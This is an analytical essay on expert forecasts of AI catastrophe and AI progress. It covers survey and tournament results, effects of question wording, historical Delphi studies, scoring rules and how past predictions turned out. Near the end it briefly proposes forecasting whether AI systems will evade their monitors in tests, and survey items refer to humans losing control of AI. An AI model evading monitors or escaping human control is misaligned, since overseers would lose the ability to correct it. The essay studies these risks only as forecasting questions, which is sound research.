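| Survey, AI Impacts | 1,580 AI researchers, most of whom got a version of the question | The same | December 2024 | Median 10% |
| Open question, Karanam | 3,718 AI researchers | Existential risk named as a main worry | Reported 2025 | 3.4% of answers |
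| Survey, Field | 111 AI experts | Agreement that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Reported 2025 | 77% |
| Survey of summit attendees | 59 AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | February 2026 | Median 25%, range 5% to 95% |
| Tournament, Hadshar | 88 superforecasters, 29 AI experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 2022 | Medians 0.38% and 3% |
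| Tournament, Hadshar | 88 superforecasters, 30 AI experts | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2022 | Medians 2.13% and 12% |
| Adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues | 11 sceptics, 11 concerned | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 2023 | Medians 0.12% and 20% |
| Continuing panel, Forecasting Research Institute | Experts and superforecasters | Arrival of AGI, if before 2100 | Spring 2026 | Medians 2050 and 2047 |
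| Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, each rating some risks | Over a million deaths, a $100 billion loss or similar harm by 2030 | Late 2025 | Mean of 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks |

### Wording, selection and real disagreement

No study has varied the question wording, the sample and the amount of discussion together, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributes to the spread in estimates. Comparisons that change one factor at a time give a rough idea of its effect.

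A question's deadline and outcome matter most, and they are also the details readers most easily overlook. The tournament's AI experts gave extinction a 0.02% chance by 2030 and a 3% chance by 2100, which is 150 times as high. They thought catastrophe by 2100 was four times as likely as extinction. These differences are reasonable because the questions are about different events. The definition of the outcome also helps explain why the Delphi panel's figures are so much higher than the tournament's, since the panel counted large financial losses as catastrophes.

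Wording changes that shouldn't matter have a smaller effect on researchers, at least when they give percentages. The AI Impacts versions of the extinction question produced medians of 5% and 10%. The higher median came from the version about people being unable to control AI, although that is only one way AI could cause extinction. Respondents may have found a specific cause easier to imagine.

The answer format can greatly change the probabilities that members of the public give. In a test that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in percentages gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X", giving a median of 1 in 30 million. AI Impacts doubts that this would carry over to its own respondents, since someone who means one in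 a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. That is a fair point about people who answer 5%, but it would be better to run the test on AI researchers.

The choice of sample changes a median by roughly a factor of ten. Superforecasters and AI experts differed eightfold on the same question in the same tournament, and the 2023 researchers and the Harvard audience tenfold on nearly the same question. Selection isn't really a separate source of spread, though, since it matters only because groups disagree.

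The adversarial collaboration gives the best evidence of real disagreement. Its participants shared a definition, a deadline and a reading list, and had two months to clear up misunderstandings, yet the two sides' medians differed by a factor of more than 160. This gap shows that better wording wouldn't remove the disagreement, but it doesn't describe the profession as a whole, because the organisers picked people who disagreed strongly.

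### Where the designs agree

The groups differ least on what to do next. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents favoured more research on AI safety, and 77% of the experts in Field's survey thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Several sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said they considered their own low estimates worryingly high, and one thought the policy should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

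The tournament's participants were asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did this even though they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Hadshar suggests that they thought work on AI was underfunded. In their final answers to a question about dividing $50 billion as if nobody were spending anything yet, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk.

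## How past expert judgements about AI turned out

Experts have been predicting when intelligent machines will arrive since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Comparing these forecasts with what happened tests their accuracy directly, which measuring agreement between panels can't do. However, this comparison is possible only for questions whose answers are now known, and most of those are about what AI systems can do rather than how much harm they cause.

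### The world of 2000, as seen from 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) describes a Delphi study at RAND that looked up to fifty years ahead. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Six panels covered science, population, automation, space, war and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart.

The automation panel estimated when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. An earlier version of the question was vaguer, and the upper quartile of its answers was "never". For the last round, Gordon and Helmer explained that the machine only had to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams.

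| Round | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 1995 | 1985 to 2025 |
| Fourth | 1990 | 1984 to 2000 |

No machine could do this in 1990 or in 2000. Systems that can read a printed test, including diagrams, and answer most of it correctly arrived only in the 2020s, so the final median was at least 30 years too early. The third round did better because its range extended to 2025. In the fourth round, the panel agreed more, but its forecast became less accurate.

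The automation panel's members also agreed unusually closely on the date. Gordon and Helmer found that, across all the panels, the middle half of the answers typically spanned about as many years as remained until the median date. That would be 26 years for a machine expected in 1990, but the middle half of the automation panel's answers spanned only 16.

The study's other forecasts had mixed results.

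| Forecast | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | In service by 1969 |
| Permanent base on the Moon | By 1984 | None yet |
| Controlled nuclear fusion as a power source | 1986 | No power station yet |
| People on Mars | By 2000 | None yet |
| World population of 5.1 billion | 2000 | About 6.1 billion |

The satellite forecast was about a project already under way, whereas AI had no timetable. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the space panel agreed closely on events in the next 15 years because its members knew the timetable for those events.

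Many of the other forecasts are hard to score. The panel expected "widespread" automatic decision-making in management by 1979, and a historian could argue either that this happened or that it didn't. Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky reports on his blog, Cold Takes, that a long search for systematic evidence of futurists' accuracy found mainly that their records are hard to judge.

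### Quotations and surveys from the early decades

For *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and colleagues ran a Delphi study with AI experts. They came up with products that AI research might lead to, and asked when each would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. This improved on the RAND study, because a prototype and a commercial product can be decades apart, and a forecaster who gives only one date can later claim it referred to the other stage.

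In a 1972 survey, Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later than that. Nobody had built such a system by 2022, so roughly six in ten were too early and the rest were right. That is a better record than the field's reputation would suggest.

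AI experts' reputation for predicting progress too early comes mostly from quotations. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would start improving themselves explosively in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. These were real mistakes, but Muehlhauser found that people exaggerate others. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as saying that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article made at least one factual error, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

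Quotations are a biased sample, because journalists and historians repeat the boldest ones. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* compares Michie's survey with a well-known dataset of AI predictions, most of them public statements. The survey has 63 respondents, while the dataset has only 11 other predictions from before 1980, plus a twelfth entry, credited to Firschein's paper, that appears to be Michie's survey again. Using this dataset to judge what experts thought in the 1970s would mean relying on a few people who chose to speak in public.

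### An error about experts and everyone else

The dataset comes from a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They reported that experts' predictions of when AI would arrive looked just like those of non-experts, which would suggest that expertise helps little in predicting this.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this result came from a misread spreadsheet. The spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert, but one column recorded how each person had reached their prediction, with "expert authority" as a possible entry. That label seems to have meant either that an expert gave no reasons or that a non-expert relied on experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently treated the 62 predictions with this label as the experts' and the other 33 as everyone else's. Some people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil,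 were therefore in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who had made them.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, although the data are sparse. People working on AGI expected it soonest, and that expectation is probably part of why they chose the field. Neither version shows which group was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future. Even if the original finding had been correct, it would have shown only that experts and non-experts gave similar answers, which could have been right.

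### The Brier score

Modern tournaments ask for probabilities on precisely worded questions, so researchers can score the answers. The usual measure is again the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that an AI system will pass a certain mathematics test by December:

score if one passes = (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81

score if none passes = (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01

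Someone who says 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time.

The score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, then on average:

expected score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change *p*(1 − *p*), and (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when the forecast *q* equals the true chance *p*. Exaggerating or hedging therefore makes the expected score worse.

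According to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), a good Brier score requires both calibration and resolution. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so their forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

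### Recent forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters in the 1960s overestimated AI progress, but recent ones have mostly underestimated it. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems, and that the actual scores were so high that they had considered them very unlikely. Forecasters in Steinhardt's 2023 contest underestimated progress again, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underestimated it by even more than those forecasters.

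The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a larger test, with 38 short-range questions, on AI and other subjects, resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than participants had expected on MATH, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

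Experts did worse at forecasting AI in Steinhardt's contest, but superforecasters did worse in the tournament. The difference may depend on which experts took part. A few benchmarks aren't enough to settle which group is better, particularly as their scores tend to rise together when a better model comes out. Neither contest shows how the general public compares, but the institute's monthly panel includes members of the public, so its resolved questions should eventually allow that comparison.

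The institute's 2026 findings show the same underestimation. On one hard coding benchmark, the median expert forecast was 14%, but a system reached 33%. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because benchmarks of this kind may use different problems at different times, which can change scores without any change in ability.

A survey of 352 AI researchers in 2016 has a better record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their forecasts of particular milestones with events and found that most errors were small. The researchers also gave 90% confidence ranges, and only one milestone fell outside its range, because AI did not beat people at the video game Angry Birds in time. This is impressive, though a range covering several decades is easy to get right. The researchers expected AI to be writing high school history essays in about 2023. The article's assessment of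 the 2022 survey is much less favourable, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the same essay task among those that experts wrongly thought were years away, a forecast that was reasonable in 2016 but not in 2022.

One reason for these misses is that benchmark scores often stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which models went from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, which led many people to expect slow progress. OpenAI's o3 then scored over 75% in December 2024. Developers also try to improve whatever a popular benchmark measures, so a forecast that ignores their efforts will probably be too low. For the same reason, a high score can exaggerate how useful a system is outside the test.

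Past forecasts have erred in both directions, so there is no standard way to correct new ones. Adjusting the 2021 forecasts for the optimism of the 1960s would have made them worse. Hadshar reports that participants in the 2022 tournament argued about this too. Some cited the poor record of forecasts about advanced AI as a reason to expect it later, while others noted that recent progress had been faster than predicted.

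### Did the more accurate forecasters worry more?

In the tournament, whether people with good short-run records gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk depends on which record you use. A consistent pattern would have been a reason to lean towards their view.

| Measure of skill | Who did better | Their long-run risk estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All 38 resolved questions | About equal | Experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters' |
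| AI progress | Experts | Higher |
| Predicting other participants' forecasts | People with lower risk estimates, within both groups | Lower |

The people who were best at predicting other people's answers gave much lower estimates of the risk. Among AI experts, the median chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 12%, but only 3% among the five best at this. Among superforecasters, the median for extinction was 0.38%, but 0.088% among the top fifth. Hadshar cites evidence that people who are good at predicting others' answers also make better short-range forecasts, but warns that the link may not extend to distant events.

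I would give the AI questions more weight than the overall score, since a good forecast of hydrogen prices says little about AI.

That makes the experts' higher estimates only somewhat more credible, because expecting faster progress explains just part of the gap. The two groups still disagreed when they had to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, and benchmark scores are not evidence about what would happen after that.

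### How little a quiet decade proves

Gordon and Helmer's war panel gave a 10% chance of another major war within ten years. No third world war occurred in that decade, but that doesn't show 10% was too high, because an event with a 10% chance fails to occur nine times out of ten.

The problem is worse for smaller probabilities. Suppose one expert gives an AI catastrophe a 5% chance in the next decade, another gives it 0.1%, and you think they are equally likely to be right. If nothing happens, the odds on the first expert become:

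0.95 / 0.999 = 0.951

One quiet decade should lower confidence in the more worried expert from 50% to about 49%. If both experts kept making the same forecasts, it would take nearly 60 quiet decades for the odds to reach 20 to 1 against her.

The two experts' Brier scores barely differ if the event doesn't happen within the decade. The first expert, who gave it a 5% chance, scores 0.0025, and the second, who gave it 0.1%, scores 0.000001. On a single benchmark question that resolves "yes", forecasts of 10% and 30% score 0.81 and 0.49, a gap more than 100 times as large. A tournament that averaged all these questions would mostly measure skill at predicting benchmarks. Even if the true probability was 5%, the second expert would get the better (lower) score 95% of the time.

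A set of forecasts about many risks is easier to test than a single forecast. The 272-expert Delphi panel gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, so if its averages are right, the expected number of these risks that cause one is at least 1.8. The panel's definition of catastrophe includes losses of $100 billion, which people can at least try to measure. If none of the 18 has caused a catastrophe by the end of 2030, the estimates will look too high, although correlated risks could all fail to happen together. If several have, it will probably be because of financial losses, and we will have learned little about how well the panel judged the risk of mass deaths.

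*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a record of each forecaster's accuracy. The questions could cover steps in the arguments for catastrophe, such as whether a system will evade its monitors in a test. Accuracy on these questions would be more relevant to AI risk than accuracy on exam scores, but it would not test forecasts of the final steps.

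### Judging methods without outcomes

Where outcomes can't decide between methods, researchers have to judge the methods in other ways. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards*, use four criteria:

- how rigorous the method is
- how well it handles uncertainty
- whether researchers with limited resources can use it
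- how useful its results are for communication and policy

They conclude that no method is best for every purpose. They more sharply criticise people who study existential risk for often repeating figures from poor applications of a method when better ones are available.

Seth Baum replied the same year in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*. He largely builds on their work, but argues that the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be. If he is right, methods that do well on the criterion about limited resources will tend to do badly on the one about rigour, and a survey shouldn't get much credit for being easy to run. His rule seems less certain for AI than for better-understood hazards, because a detailed model of how people might lose control of AI takes far more work than a survey but still rests mostly on opinion.

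Baum also points out that the probability of an existential catastrophe depends on how severe an event has to be before humanity can't recover. Two experts could agree on the chance that AI causes a global disaster and still disagree about the existential risk if only one of them expects the survivors to rebuild.

Finally, he objects to treating the probability as the goal. He argues that decisions only sometimes depend on it, and that an analysis should start from a choice somebody actually faces.
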